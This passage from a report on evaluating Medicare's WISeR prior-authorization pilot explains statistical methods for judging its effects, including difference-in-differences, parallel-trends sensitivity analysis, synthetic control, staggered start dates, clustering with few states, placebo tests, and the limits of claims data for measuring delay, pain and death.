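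That 14 percent rise in a year is odd because it would sharply reverse the earlier trend. The number of traditional Medicare members receiving pain treatments of the kind WISeR covers fell from about 1 million in 2019 to 908,000 in 2024. Levin-Scherz notes that the raw figures are average counts of procedures per state in Epic Cosmos, a database of electronic health records. Such counts also rise when more clinics join the database. If clinics joined faster outside the pilot states, part of the apparent effect of WISeR would come from a change in record-keeping. Levin-Scherz adds that the counts are not restricted to Medicare members, whereas the University of Minnesota describes a comparison of traditional Medicare patients. If other patients are included, the study probably understates the effect on Medicare patients.

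To check for problems like these, Neprash and Barnett sensibly looked at services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but left out. Prior authorization could not have affected these services, so any gap between pilot and comparison states would suggest another cause.

| Services | Pilot states | Other states | Raw gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections | −7% | +14% | 21 points |
| Other WISeR services | −22% | −4% | 18 points |
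| Planned for WISeR but left out | −2% | +5% | 7 points |

The researchers found no statistically significant change in the services that CMS left out, and the University of Minnesota takes this as support for the conclusion that prior authorization caused the decline. It does support that conclusion, but less strongly than it seems to, because the 7-point gap for those services runs in the same direction as the others and is a third of the size of the gap for injections. The 7-point gap may be chance, since CMS postponed only two services and both are rare. If it reflects a general drift, WISeR would account for about 14 and 11 points of the raw gaps of 21 and 18, and would still have considerably cut the use of the services it covered.

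### Why a flat past is weak reassurance

Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the gap between the two groups was steady for years beforehand and arguing that it would have stayed steady without the policy. Abadie and colleagues call this check "usually a good idea—but not always".

Similar trends before a pilot don't rule out something new happening on its start date. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from two economists, in which boys and girls grow at the same pace until about 13 and then diverge, but the bar mitzvahs that boys have at 13 do not make them taller. Ten years of identical spending trends in Oklahoma and its neighbors would not have predicted the new payment rate for skin substitutes.

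The usual test assumes that the regions' trends were parallel before the policy and rejects this only on strong evidence, so with noisy data it will often miss a real divergence. Roth, in *Pre-test with Caution*, found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted estimates for the years around a policy, and could examine 12 of them in detail. None of the 12 discussed how large a divergence its data could rule out. For each study, Roth calculated the steady drift that the test would catch only half the time, and how far that drift would distort the results. In the worst case, the distortion was larger than the study's reported effect, and a 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value only 24 percent of the time, instead of 95.

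Passing the test for similar trends before the pilot can make the estimate worse. Suppose a pilot has no effect, but waits in the pilot region are growing by 2 days a year more than in the comparison region. Measured relative to the last year before the pilot, the gap is −2 days the year before that and +2 days in the pilot's first year, so a researcher should notice the drift. If, by chance, the gap in the last year before the pilot came out 2 days too low, those figures become 0 and +4. The regions then appear to have had the same trend before the pilot, and the pilot appears to have added 4 days to waits instead of 2.

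| Gap between the regions, in days | Two years before | Last year before | First pilot year |
|---|---|---|---|
| True drift | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| With the chance error | −2 | −2 | +2 |

The years before the pilot now look perfectly flat, so the study passes the test. But the error that hid the drift also doubles the false effect, from 2 days of apparent harm to 4. In Roth's simulations of published studies, the distortion among results that passed was usually worse than the average distortion, and sometimes more than twice as large.

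*Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes a more demanding test, which puts the burden on researchers to show that the earlier differences were negligible. The paper applies this test to an existing data set and finds that the original effects might be due to trends that the usual tests could not detect. Data from more earlier periods also help. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog favors ten earlier periods over a few, partly because differing trends would have had more time to appear. For WISeR, CMS holds many years of claims, so a longer record would take little extra work.

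### How large a break would overturn the finding

*A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (Rambachan and Roth, 2023) replaces the yes-or-no test of parallel trends with a measure of degree. It allows the trends to diverge after the pilot starts, but limits the divergence based on how much they diverged before. The researcher then reports how far this limit can be loosened before the conclusion fails.

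Suppose the gap in average waits between the pilot and comparison regions changed by +1, −2 and +1 days in the three years before the pilot, and then by +6 days in its first year. The largest change before the pilot was 2 days. Let M be the multiple of that change that the researcher will tolerate.

| M | Largest break allowed | Range for the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly parallel) | 0 days | 6 days |
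| 1 | 2 days | 4 to 8 days |
| 2 | 4 days | 2 to 10 days |
| 3 | 6 days | 0 to 12 days |

The range of possible effects reaches zero at M = 3, which researchers call the breakdown value. Denying the harm would require arguing that, just as the pilot began, the trend happened to break three times as badly as in the worst recent year. Sampling error lowers the breakdown value. If the estimate of 6 days has a margin of plus or minus 1.5 days, the range reaches zero at about M = 2.25. The limit applies to each year separately, so the permitted drift doubles by the second year, and an effect of 6 days would then have a range of 2 to 10 days even at M = 1.

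If the pilot regions were already drifting steadily away from the others, a limit on how much that drift can change from year to year fits better. Suppose the gap grew by exactly 2 days a year before the pilot and by 6 days in the pilot's first year. If the drift would have continued unchanged, the pilot's effect was 4 days. If the yearly drift could have changed by up to 1 day, the effect was between 3 and 5 days. The range includes zero only if the drift could have changed by at least 4 days.

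*How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) applies the method to the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. A simple comparison suggests that the expansion raised insurance coverage by 6.18 percentage points, and according to the accompanying *HonestDiD* page, the usual test found no sign of diverging trends beforehand. The conclusion that coverage rose holds until the break from parallel trends after the expansion is somewhere between 1.5 and 2 times as large as the worst one before it. This is moderately reassuring, and much more informative than knowing that the study passed the usual test.

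The same calculation is a harder test for officials who report that a pilot did no harm. With the history above and an estimated effect of zero, the true effect could be a delay of 2 days at M = 1 and 6 days at M = 3. Whether that is reassuring depends on how long a delay must be to matter to patients and how much the earlier years fluctuated. The method is also of little use when something unprecedented happens on the start date. Nothing in the years before 2026 resembled a 90 percent cut in the payment for skin substitutes, so no reasonable multiple of past fluctuations would cover it.

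### Building a comparison from several regions

Often no single region resembles the pilot region, and neither does the average of all the others. Synthetic control uses a weighted average of the comparison regions, with weights chosen so that the average follows the pilot region's past as closely as possible. The weights add up to one, and none can be negative. The path of this average after the policy begins is the estimate of what would have happened without it.

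In this invented example, region A has steady waits and waits in region B are rising quickly.

| Average wait in days | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Pilot year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Region B | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Simple average of A and B | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| Blend: ¾ A + ¼ B | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Pilot region | 14 | 16 | 18 | 26 |

Waits rose from 18 to 26 days in the pilot region and from 24 to 28 days in the simple average, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 8 − 4 = 4 days. This estimate is too low because waits in the simple average were already growing twice as fast as in the pilot region. The blend matches the pilot region in all three earlier years and gives an effect of 26 − 20 = 6 days.

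Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used the method in 2010 to study a tobacco tax and anti-smoking campaign that California began in 1989. Their synthetic California was about a third Utah, with smaller shares of Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes per person a year than the synthetic state predicted. To test whether the gap could be chance, they applied the same procedure to 38 states that had no such program. None diverged from its synthetic version as much as California did, relative to how closely the two had matched before 1989.

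Synthetic control does better than ordinary difference-in-differences when there are only a few pilot regions, their trends differ from the average, and there is a long, stable record to match. Oklahoma is a hard case for the method. A good blend would consist of states that also spent heavily on skin substitutes, so that the new payment rate would affect the blend about as much as Oklahoma. But a weighted average cannot exceed its highest member, and if few states spent as much as Oklahoma, no blend will match it. National spending on skin substitutes also grew more than twentyfold between 2019 and 2024, which leaves little stable history. With a short record, the blend may match random fluctuations and drift away once they fade.

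### When a policy starts everywhere at once

All these methods need some regions without the policy. Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program had almost none. Congress created it in March 2010, and from October 2012 Medicare cut payments to hospitals where too many patients returned within 30 days of leaving, at first only for heart failure, heart attacks and pneumonia. Some doctors feared that hospitals would avoid readmitting patients who needed a bed, and that some of them would die. Most general hospitals faced the penalties from the same date, so researchers had to compare hospitals with their own past.

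In a 2018 *JAMA Cardiology* paper, Gupta, Allen and colleagues followed 115,245 heart failure patients at 416 hospitals that belonged to a quality-improvement registry. Readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0 percent before the program to 18.4 percent once the penalties began, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2 to 8.6 percent. Deaths after heart failure were already rising before 2010, so the penalties may not explain the increase.

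In *JAMA* the same year, Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues tried to allow for the earlier rise. They divided about 8 million Medicare hospital stays between 2005 and 2015 into four 30-month periods and measured how deaths within 30 days of discharge changed from each period to the next.

| Change in the death rate, in percentage points | Before the program | After the announcement | After penalties began |
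|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |

If the death rate would have kept changing as it had earlier, the penalty period added 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.40 for pneumonia, or 25 and 40 extra deaths per 10,000 patients discharged. For heart attacks, deaths fell after the announcement.

Khera, Dharmarajan and colleagues, also writing in 2018, in *JAMA Network Open*, used Medicare records from much the same years but concluded that the program had not changed the trend in deaths after discharge. The death rate rose from 7.4 to 9.2 percent for heart failure between 2006 and 2014, and from 7.6 to 8.6 percent for pneumonia, but when they fitted a line through the monthly figures, they found no change in slope at either the announcement or the first penalties.

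The two teams disagree mainly about what would have happened otherwise. Wadhera and colleagues assumed that the change between two early periods would have repeated, while Khera and colleagues assumed that a monthly trend would have continued. An extra 0.25 points over 30 months is less than 0.01 points a month, and ordinary monthly variation could easily hide such a small change in the trend. Finding no significant change in the trend is therefore weak evidence against the harm, for the same reason that a flat past is weak evidence for parallel trends.

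The studies also differ in when they start counting deaths. Wadhera and colleagues found no significant increase over the earlier trend when they counted deaths within 45 days of admission instead of 30 days of discharge. Khera and colleagues found that deaths in hospital from heart failure fell from 4.3 to 3.5 percent. If hospitals were sending dying patients home or to hospices sooner, deaths in hospital would fall and deaths after discharge would rise without any additional person dying. Hospitals may also have begun treating milder cases without admitting them, which would leave a sicker group in the figures. A large increase in deaths seems unlikely, but these studies cannot rule out a small one, which would still mean thousands of deaths.

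In a 2021 paper in the *American Economic Review*, the economist Atul Gupta partly made up for the missing comparison by comparing hospitals that faced large penalties with hospitals that faced small ones. Readmissions fell more at the hospitals facing large penalties, without a matching rise in deaths. But those hospitals faced large penalties because their readmissions had been high, so regression to the mean is a concern here too. If Medicare had started the penalties in some regions first, ideally chosen at random, researchers could at least have compared hospitals with and without penalties over the same years.

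## Different start dates and few regions

Governments that start in some regions first often add others later. Medicare's ambulance pilot began in three states and then spread to more. Later starts add evidence, but the simple form of difference-in-differences handles only one start date. The method researchers long used for several start dates can make a real harm look like a benefit. A pilot may also cover so few regions that the usual error margins are far too narrow.

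### How the standard regression uses regions already in the pilot

For decades, researchers with several regions and start dates ran a single regression. It assumes that each region has its own usual level, that each period shifts all regions by the same amount, and that the pilot adds a fixed amount wherever it is running. For waiting times:

wait = region's level + period's shift + δ × (1 if the pilot is running, 0 if not) + error

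Researchers use a computer to find the values that fit the data best, and they report δ as the pilot's effect. With one pilot region, one comparison region and two periods, δ equals the result of the simple subtraction, such as the 18 days in the earlier example. According to *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022), if the pilot affects some places more than others, δ is generally still a sound average in that simple case, but not when start dates vary.

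Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, showed that when start dates vary, the regression estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. In each comparison, one group starts the pilot and the other does not change its status. A region that joined last year does not change its status this year, so the regression uses it as a comparison for regions that are just joining. But that region's outcomes already reflect the pilot, including any harm that is still developing. Economists call this a "forbidden" comparison, and CRAN's *Introduction to DiD with Multiple Time*, a guide to a widely used software package, labels it "bad."

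### A harm that looks like a benefit

Suppose region A starts the pilot in period 2 and region B in period 3, and waits in both regions would not have changed without it. The table shows two ways the pilot might lengthen waits.

| Extra days of waiting | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows: region A | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Harm grows: region B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Harm fades: region A | 0 | 10 | 4 |
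| Harm fades: region B | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the growing-harm example, waits rise by 4 days in A between periods 1 and 2 and stay the same in B, which has not started, so the estimate of 4 days is correct. Between periods 2 and 3, waits rise by 4 days in B and by 6 days in A, so comparing B with A gives 4 − 6 = −2. The pilot appears to have shortened waits in B by 2 days, although it lengthened them by 4.

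If the harm fades instead, the comparison overstates it. Waits in B rise by 10 days while waits in A fall by 6, so the comparison gives 10 − (−6) = 16 days, when the true effect in B is 10.

With these two regions and three periods, the regression weights the sound and forbidden comparisons equally, so its estimate of the growing harm is (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1 day. The true average, over the three cases in which a region had the pilot, is (4 + 10 + 4) ÷ 3 = 6 days. If the delay in A had reached 14 days instead of 10, the forbidden comparison would have given −6 and the regression −1, so a pilot that lengthened waits everywhere would seem to have shortened them. Baker and colleagues warn that such regressions can produce estimates with the wrong sign, and think that they have almost certainly misled researchers in real studies.

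Adding a region C that never joins the pilot helps, but doesn't fix the problem.

| Estimated average delay, in days | Regression on A and B | Regression on A, B and C | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm grows | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Harm fades | 13 | 10 | 8 |

With region C included, the regression gives zero weight to the 10-day delay in A in period 3. Without region C, the weight is negative, so each extra day that patients in A wait lowers the estimated harm by half a day. Callaway and Sant'Anna, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), give such negative weights as one reason to abandon the standard regression.

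An AI gatekeeper's effects could plausibly grow or fade over time. A backlog grows for as long as requests arrive faster than reviewers can answer them, while trouble with new forms and portals should fade. WISeR's estimated effect on steroid injections, for example, faded after the first quarter. Officials who want to show that a pilot did no harm should worry more about growing effects, because the regression understates them and they are the ones patients most need someone to notice.

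### Estimates that use only clean comparisons

The newer methods never use a region already in the pilot as a comparison. Suppose waits everywhere would have risen by one day per period without the pilot, and the pilot adds the growing harm from the example.

| Average wait in days | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (starts in period 2) | 14 | 19 | 26 |
| Region B (starts in period 3) | 20 | 21 | 26 |
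| Region C (never starts) | 15 | 16 | 17 |

Callaway and Sant'Anna estimate a separate effect for each start date in each period. They measure the change in the outcome since the last period before the start, then subtract the change over the same time in regions that have not started.

- Region A in period 2: waits rose by 5 days, against 1 day in B and C, so the effect is 4 days.
- Region A in period 3: waits rose by 12 days since period 1, against 2 days in C, so the effect is 10 days.
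- Region B in period 3: waits rose by 5 days since period 2, against 1 day in C, so the effect is 4 days.

Researchers can then average these effects to suit the question. The plain average is 6 days, which is correct. Averaging by time since the start gives 4 days in the first period and 10 in the second, which shows that the harm is growing, a pattern that a single δ would have hidden.

Sun and Abraham keep the regression but replace the single δ with a separate effect for each combination of start date and time since the start. Baker and colleagues show that this gives exactly the same estimates as Callaway and Sant'Anna's method when the comparison regions never join the pilot.

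Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess first predict what each region's waits would have been without the pilot, estimating region levels and period shifts only from places and times where the pilot was not running. In the example, A started at 14 days and waits elsewhere rose by 2 days by period 3, so the prediction for A is 16 days. The actual wait was 26 days, so the effect is again 10 days.

These methods can disagree on real data because they rely on different versions of parallel trends. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess use all the earlier periods, which can make the estimate more precise but requires the regions to have moved in parallel during those periods too. Callaway and Sant'Anna need parallel trends only from the last period before the start. Researchers also have to choose whether to compare against regions that never join, regions that have yet to join, or both. Regions that never join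 may be unlike the rest. For example, seven of the ten states that had not expanded Medicaid were in the South. Regions that join later may have joined because their outcomes were getting worse. Baker and colleagues prefer to use both groups in their study of Medicaid, but advise dropping any group for which parallel trends are implausible.

Without region C in the example, nobody could estimate the effect in period 3, because both remaining regions would have the pilot by then. A government that extends a pilot everywhere therefore can no longer measure its later effects this way, and those effects matter most if the harm grows over time.

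Medical researchers have been slow to adopt the newer estimators. *Difference-in-Differences for Health Policy and Practice* (Feng, Ganguli and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 difference-in-differences studies from three leading medical journals, published between January 2022 and November 2024. Twenty had different start dates. Of these, nine still used the old regression for their main result, ten used a method that allows for different start dates, and one did not make its method clear. The paper describes a growing consensus that researchers should use the newer estimators by default. It also cites a large reanalysis of published work in which the newer estimators sometimes gave much smaller effects, and often wider error margins.

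### What a second start date can add

Different start dates cause problems for the old regression, but a good design can use them to help separate the pilot's effect from other events. If all regions start on the same date, anything else that happens then can be mistaken for an effect of the pilot. With different dates, unrelated events are much less likely to occur in every group of regions just as it joins.

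Staggered start dates could have helped evaluators separate WISeR's effects from those of a Medicare payment cut. All six states officially started on 1 January 2026, the day Medicare cut its payment for skin substitutes nationwide. Suppose three states had started in January and three in July. If use of the pilot's services had then dropped in July in the second group but not in states outside the pilot, the payment cut would have been a poor explanation. Evaluators could also have checked whether delays in the second group were shorter once the companies had some practice. However, clinics in the July states would have had longer to bring treatments forward before the pilot began. The best way for governments to choose the order is at random.

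WISeR had one official start date, so the forbidden comparison does not arise if evaluators use that date. The regression then estimates the average effect over the months since January, whether the effect grew or faded.

It would be better to keep the official start date for all six states and also report Ohio separately, even though Ohio's portal opened late and its company had planned to approve everything until its system was ready. A later date for Ohio would depend on how badly the launch went. Patients who waited because the portal was closed would also count as part of the "before" period, which would raise the baseline and lower the measured harm.

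CMS says its list of six states is for the ["initial performance year"]. If it adds states later, the start dates will differ, and evaluators will need one of the newer methods.

### Why a million patients are not a million observations

Baker and colleagues also illustrate the problem of having few regions. They estimate how the expansion of Medicaid affected deaths among adults aged 20 to 64, separately for the states that expanded in 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2019. They find no significant change in three of the groups, but death rates rose in the 2015 group. The data for that group cover 171 counties in only three states, Alaska, Indiana and Pennsylvania. A surge in overdose deaths across one of those states would affect dozens of counties at once and could be mistaken for an effect of Medicaid. The researchers present the exercise as a teaching example and warn that results for such small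 groups may be too noisy.

The average patient wait in a state varies by chance for two reasons. Individual patients differ, and this source of variation shrinks as researchers count more of them. The whole state may also have a bad year, for example because a large hospital closes a clinic or nurses go on strike, and counting more patients in that state doesn't reduce that variation.

Suppose individual waits vary with a standard deviation of 30 days, and a state's average drifts by about 2 days from one year to the next for reasons of its own. An evaluator compares 200,000 patients in six pilot states with 850,000 in the other 44. Treating every patient as independent gives a standard error of

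30 × √(2/200,000 + 2/850,000) ≈ 0.1 days,

or a margin of about 0.2 days either way. (Each group has two averages, one before and one after, hence the 2s.) Counting the states instead gives

2 × √(1/6 + 1/44) ≈ 0.9 days,

or a margin of about 1.7 days. An estimate of zero would seem to rule out a delay of even half a day under the first calculation, while the second shows that the delay could be a day and a half. With a single pilot state the margin is about 4 days. Tripling the number of patients would hardly change the 1.7 or the 4.

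In *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004) tested the method on made-up laws, using American survey data on about 540,000 women's wages from 1979 to 1999. For each fake law, they chose 25 states at random and a random start year between 1985 and 1995, then estimated the law's effect on wages. Since there was no law, a sound method should find a statistically significant effect about 5 percent of the time. When they treated the women as independent observations, they found one 67.5 percent of the time.

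Allowing for shocks that everyone in a state shares in a given year reduced the rate of false findings only to 44 percent, because the shocks last. A state with unusually high wages one year tends to have them the next year too, so 21 years of data from one state contain far less information than 21 separate observations. When the researchers instead switched the fake laws on and off at random from year to year, the rate fell to 5 percent.

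Reducing the number of states hardly changed the rate of false findings, which was still 38 percent with six states. Using fewer years did reduce it, but also made the method less likely to detect a real effect. The last column shows how often the method detected a 2 percent effect that the researchers had added to the data.

| Years of data (50 states) | Found an effect when there was none | Found a real 2 percent effect |
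|---|---|---|
| 21 | 49% | 66% |
| 7 | 15% | 64% |
| 5 | 8% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 28% |

With two years of data and 25 states on each side, the error margins were about right, but the method missed the real effect in nearly three-quarters of the simulations. Comparing six states with 44 makes the margin about one and a half times as wide, so the method would miss the effect even more often.

Most discussion of this study concerns false discoveries, but margins of error that are too narrow are just as misleading when officials claim that a pilot did no harm. Such a margin around an estimate near zero rules out harms that may well have happened.

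### Clustering and its limits

The usual correction is clustering, which takes the difference between each patient's actual wait and the wait the regression predicted, and adds up these differences within each state. It then bases the error margin on how much the totals vary between states, instead of treating each patient's difference as separate. If a strike made every patient in a state wait longer than predicted, their differences would add up to a large total and widen the margin.

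The clusters should be the units that the government chose for the pilot, even if the data list patients, clinics or counties. In WISeR, those units are states. Clustering by clinic would treat a hundred clinics in Oklahoma as a hundred separate tests of the pilot. Feng and colleagues found that only 20 of their 42 studies clustered at the right level.

Clustering also needs many regions both inside and outside the pilot. Feng and colleagues suggest at least 25 or 30 of each, and WISeR has six in the pilot. With only one pilot state, the regression can set δ to match that state's change exactly, so the state's unexplained total is zero and the formula counts no chance variation in its result. With six states, the same problem occurs to a lesser degree. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) warns that this may cause severe over-rejection,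 meaning that researchers find effects far more often than they should.

Bertrand and colleagues recommend a simpler method when there are few states. Researchers average the years before the law into one figure per state, do the same for the years after it, and adjust the significance test for the small number of states. In their simulations this worked well with as few as ten states. It also makes clear how much evidence there is, because six pilot states give only six before-and-after changes.

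### The wild bootstrap

Another remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap. Researchers create thousands of artificial data sets in which the pilot has no effect, then count how often these produce an estimate at least as large as the one from the real data.

1. Fit the regression on the assumption that the pilot did nothing, and keep the unexplained differences.
2. Toss a coin for each state. On tails, reverse the sign of every difference in that state, so that waits longer than predicted become shorter than predicted.
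3. Add the differences back to the predictions to make an artificial data set, and estimate the pilot's effect in it.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often the artificial result is at least as large as the real one, relative to its error margin.

Tossing one coin per state keeps each state's patients and years together, so the artificial data retain shocks that a state's patients share or that last for years. Feng and colleagues report that the method performs well in simulations with about five clusters but tends to be too conservative when only a small share of the regions are in the pilot.

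With only one pilot state, the test almost never finds harm, however severe. The coin flip can only keep or reverse that state's change, so the artificial effect is about as large as the real one either way. A company could truthfully report this result as "no statistically significant effect" in its state. Roth and colleagues add that the method relies on strong assumptions about how similar the regions are.

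### Learning from the states outside the pilot

WISeR has six pilot states and 44 others. Conley and Taber's *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes* presents a method for this situation, which uses the regions without a policy to learn how far a region's average drifts by chance. For WISeR, the evaluator would take the change in waits in each of the 44 other states and subtract the average change to get that state's drift. If none drifted by more than 4 days, a 6-day rise in Washington probably isn't chance. For all six pilot states together, the evaluator would repeatedly draw six of the 44 drifts, average them, and see how often the average is as large as the estimate.

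According to *Inference with few treated units* (2025), researchers using this method need not assume how long shocks last, because they can estimate this from the comparison states. But they must assume that the pilot states drift in the same way as the others. Average waits usually fluctuate more in a state with few patients than in Texas, so a method that lumps small and large states together will set the margin too wide for Texas and too narrow for the small states. Ferman and Pinto later adjusted the method for differences in size. Unmeasured differences remain a problem, and so do differences in how much the pilot harms each state, because researchers cannot estimate the variation these add from the 44 other states. *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* adapts both versions to pilots with several start dates.

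Conley and Taber also acknowledge that even an unlimited number of comparison states would not bring the estimate itself closer to the truth, because it would still reflect chance events in the six pilot states. Better methods can measure this uncertainty accurately, but only more pilot regions can reduce it much.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test, as used in the study of California's tobacco program, estimates an effect for places where the pilot didn't run. The evaluator picks six states at random and calculates the effect as if they were the pilot states. Repeating this many times shows what differences arise without any pilot. The p-value is the share of selections, including the actual pilot states, that give an effect at least as large as theirs.

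There are 15,890,700 ways to choose six states out of 50, which is more than enough to show that a result for all six is rare. In practice, a few thousand random choices will do. The spread of the fake effects also helps to judge a finding of no harm. If 95 percent of them fall within 1.7 days of zero, the analysis would usually fail to detect a pilot that lengthened waits by a day.

A claim about one company is much harder to support. Each company in WISeR has one state, and there are only 50 states to compare, so the p-value can't fall below 1 in 50, or 2 percent. A state would need the largest or second-largest change in the country to pass the usual 5 percent threshold, since third place gives 6 percent. The other five pilot states make bad placebos because each has its own gatekeeper, and leaving them out raises the lowest possible p-value to 1 in 45.

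When all six companies are tested, there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one of their states would land in the top two by luck, even if none of the companies had any effect. The standard correction divides the 5 percent threshold by six, so a company's result would have to be rarer than 1 in 120. With 50 states, the rarest possible result is 1 in 50. A regional comparison alone therefore cannot show convincingly that one of the six companies was worse than the rest, and it cannot show that any of them was harmless.

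The p-value also has its usual meaning only if the government could equally well have picked any other set of states. Bertrand and colleagues note that their fake laws could serve as a significance test if real laws were randomly assigned. CMS chose the WISeR states deliberately, partly for how much of the relevant care they provided. States chosen for a high volume of injections might also have less stable injection rates, so an ordinary fluctuation there would look unusual beside the rest of the country. The test still measures how unusual the pilot states were, but not the probability that chance produced the result.

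Evaluators can reduce this problem by using only fake pilots that CMS could plausibly have chosen. Since CMS planned its comparisons within claims regions, a fairer test would pick as many states from each region as the real pilot did. Oklahoma and Texas belong to a region of seven states, and Arizona and Washington to one of ten. New Jersey's region has four states and the District of Columbia. Ohio shares its region only with Kentucky. This leaves 21 × 45 × 5 × 2 = 9,450 possible pilots, still enough to judge the six states together. But for Innovaccer in Ohio, the only possible placebo is Kentucky, so the p-value could never be lower than one half.

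## Which harms the data can show: delay, illness and death

Medicare's records include each member's date of death but not how much pain a member was in during a given week. Requiring approval for back injections is far more likely to cause pain than death, yet evaluators who rely on existing records will measure deaths more accurately than pain.

### What claims record and what they miss

Most studies of Medicare use claims, the bills that providers send in for payment. A claim lists the patient, the treatment, the diagnosis and the date.

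| Possible harm | What Medicare's records contain | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Longer wait | Date of treatment | Date on which the doctor asked for it |
| Treatment that nobody requested | Nothing | Who needed it, and why nobody asked |
| Worse substitute | Surgery, other procedures, most prescriptions | Over-the-counter drugs, and whether the substitute worked |
| Emergency visit | Date, hospital and diagnosis | Whether a refusal led to it |
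| Pain | Nothing direct | Nearly all of it |
| Death | Date | Usually the cause |

WISeR's companies log the date of each request, and CMS collects their processing times. Outside the pilot states no request is required, so there are no logs to compare with. For treatments that patients have regularly, evaluators can partly fill this gap with claims. If the usual time between injections grew from 90 to 118 days in the pilot states but stayed at 90 elsewhere, claims alone would show a 28-day delay. Bill Curry, the Oklahoma farmer who had to come back about a month later for his usual injection, would appear in such a comparison. Someone waiting for a first injection would not, because there is no earlier injection to measure from. The nearest substitute is the first visit for back pain, but that may come months before anyone considers an injection.

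Waiting times measured from gaps between claims also leave out patients who give up on treatment. Suppose eight patients wait 30 days and two would have to wait 100, an average of 44 days. If those two give up and go untreated, the claims contain only the other eight, and the measured average falls to 30 days.

A patient whose doctor never asks for approval appears in neither the company's log nor the claims. Evaluators see only a lower regional total, such as the fall in injections that Neprash and Barnett measured, and can't distinguish these patients from those a company refused or those who no longer needed an injection.

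Substitute treatments are easier to find. A patient who doesn't get an injection may have surgery, physical therapy or a prescription for stronger painkillers, and Medicare will usually have a record of these, though not of ibuprofen from the supermarket. Claims also record emergency visits and hospital stays well, but these are hard to link to the gatekeeper because older people go to hospital for many reasons. Counting only visits for back pain, among people who had back treatment before the pilot, would remove most of the unrelated ones.

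Evaluators can measure pain only by asking people about it, and the answers can mislead. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the chance to apply for Medicaid. Winners reported better health about a month after gaining coverage, before they had used noticeably more care. *Medicaid and Mortality* (Miller, Johnson and Wherry, 2019) reports that this early improvement was about two-thirds as large as the one measured more than a year later. The Oregon researchers concluded that some of it might be the pleasure of winning. Patients angry about a refusal might likewise report more pain than they otherwise would. Asking whether they can drive or climb the stairs would probably give more reliable answers than asking how they feel.

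### What patients do when a drug needs approval

The best evidence on care that patients never receive comes from Medicare's drug coverage, where chance decided who faced prior authorization. Private companies run the plans, and each plan chooses which drugs need approval. If people with low incomes don't choose a plan, Medicare often assigns them one at random from several in their region. *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024) used this lottery to study prescriptions from 2007 to 2015. It compared people in the same region and year whose plans covered the same drug, some with prior authorization and some without. About 91 percent stayed in their assigned plan. People with low incomes pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price differences could not explain the results.

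Prior authorization reduced the use of a drug by 26.9 percent. About half of the patients who went without it took another drug of the same type, and the other half took none. The requirement reduced use about as much as charging patients an extra $441 per prescription would have. Its effect was slightly larger among older and non-white patients. It was smaller for types of drug with large benefits, which suggests that the requirement spared some of the more valuable treatments.

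The prescription data show when a patient collected a drug, but not whether anyone asked for approval. If a patient collected nothing, the request might have been refused, or the doctor might never have sent the form. Brot and colleagues therefore had to use refusal rates from other studies to estimate the cost of the paperwork. Their estimate was about $10 per person a year, compared with $96 saved on drugs. They call the savings clear but can't say whether these were worth the treatment that patients lost.

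Forms and faxes from before 2016 are a poor guide to how fast today's software answers, and drugs are easier to replace than surgery. But the findings show why evaluators of a system that approves or denies care should also count substitute treatments. If half of the patients who lose a treatment switch to something similar, a study that counts only the original treatment exaggerates the loss of care.

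A comparison within a region can also come from rules rather than chance. *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden* (Alpert and Sun, 2025) uses age limits in Medicaid's rules, where children on one side of the limit need approval for a drug that children on the other side can get without it. Neither study depends on two regions following the same trend.

### What CMS plans to measure in WISeR

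CMS plans to audit the companies' decisions and collect their processing times, resubmissions and appeals. It also plans to survey providers and patients about how easy it is to send a request, how clear the requirements are, how quickly the company answers and how well it explains its decision. The listed topics do not include pain or what happened to the patient afterwards. Either CMS or the companies will run the survey. If the companies do, they will collect answers that help determine their own fees.

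CMS writes that "assessing quality for each item or service area is infeasible" because the services vary widely and some have no validated quality measure. It plans instead to track patients' later health outcomes. These may include surgery and new painkiller prescriptions, as signs that the original problem persists, along with adverse events, unplanned hospital stays, emergency visits and deaths.

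A single survey of pain and mobility, run in both the pilot and comparison states, would have covered most of the patients whom the pilot affects. According to KFF, 86 percent of the people who received at least one of the 13 services nationwide in 2024 had some kind of orthopedic pain treatment. A separate measure for each service would be hard to manage, and some of the services are too rare to study.

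The downstream measures are also ambiguous. CMS expects refusals to steer patients towards "safer, more effective, or higher-value alternatives", so it would count some substitution as success, but it also lists extra use of alternative services as a warning sign. If physical therapy rose by 10 percent in the pilot states, a supporter could call it better care and a critic could use the same claims data to call it the result of refusing people injections.

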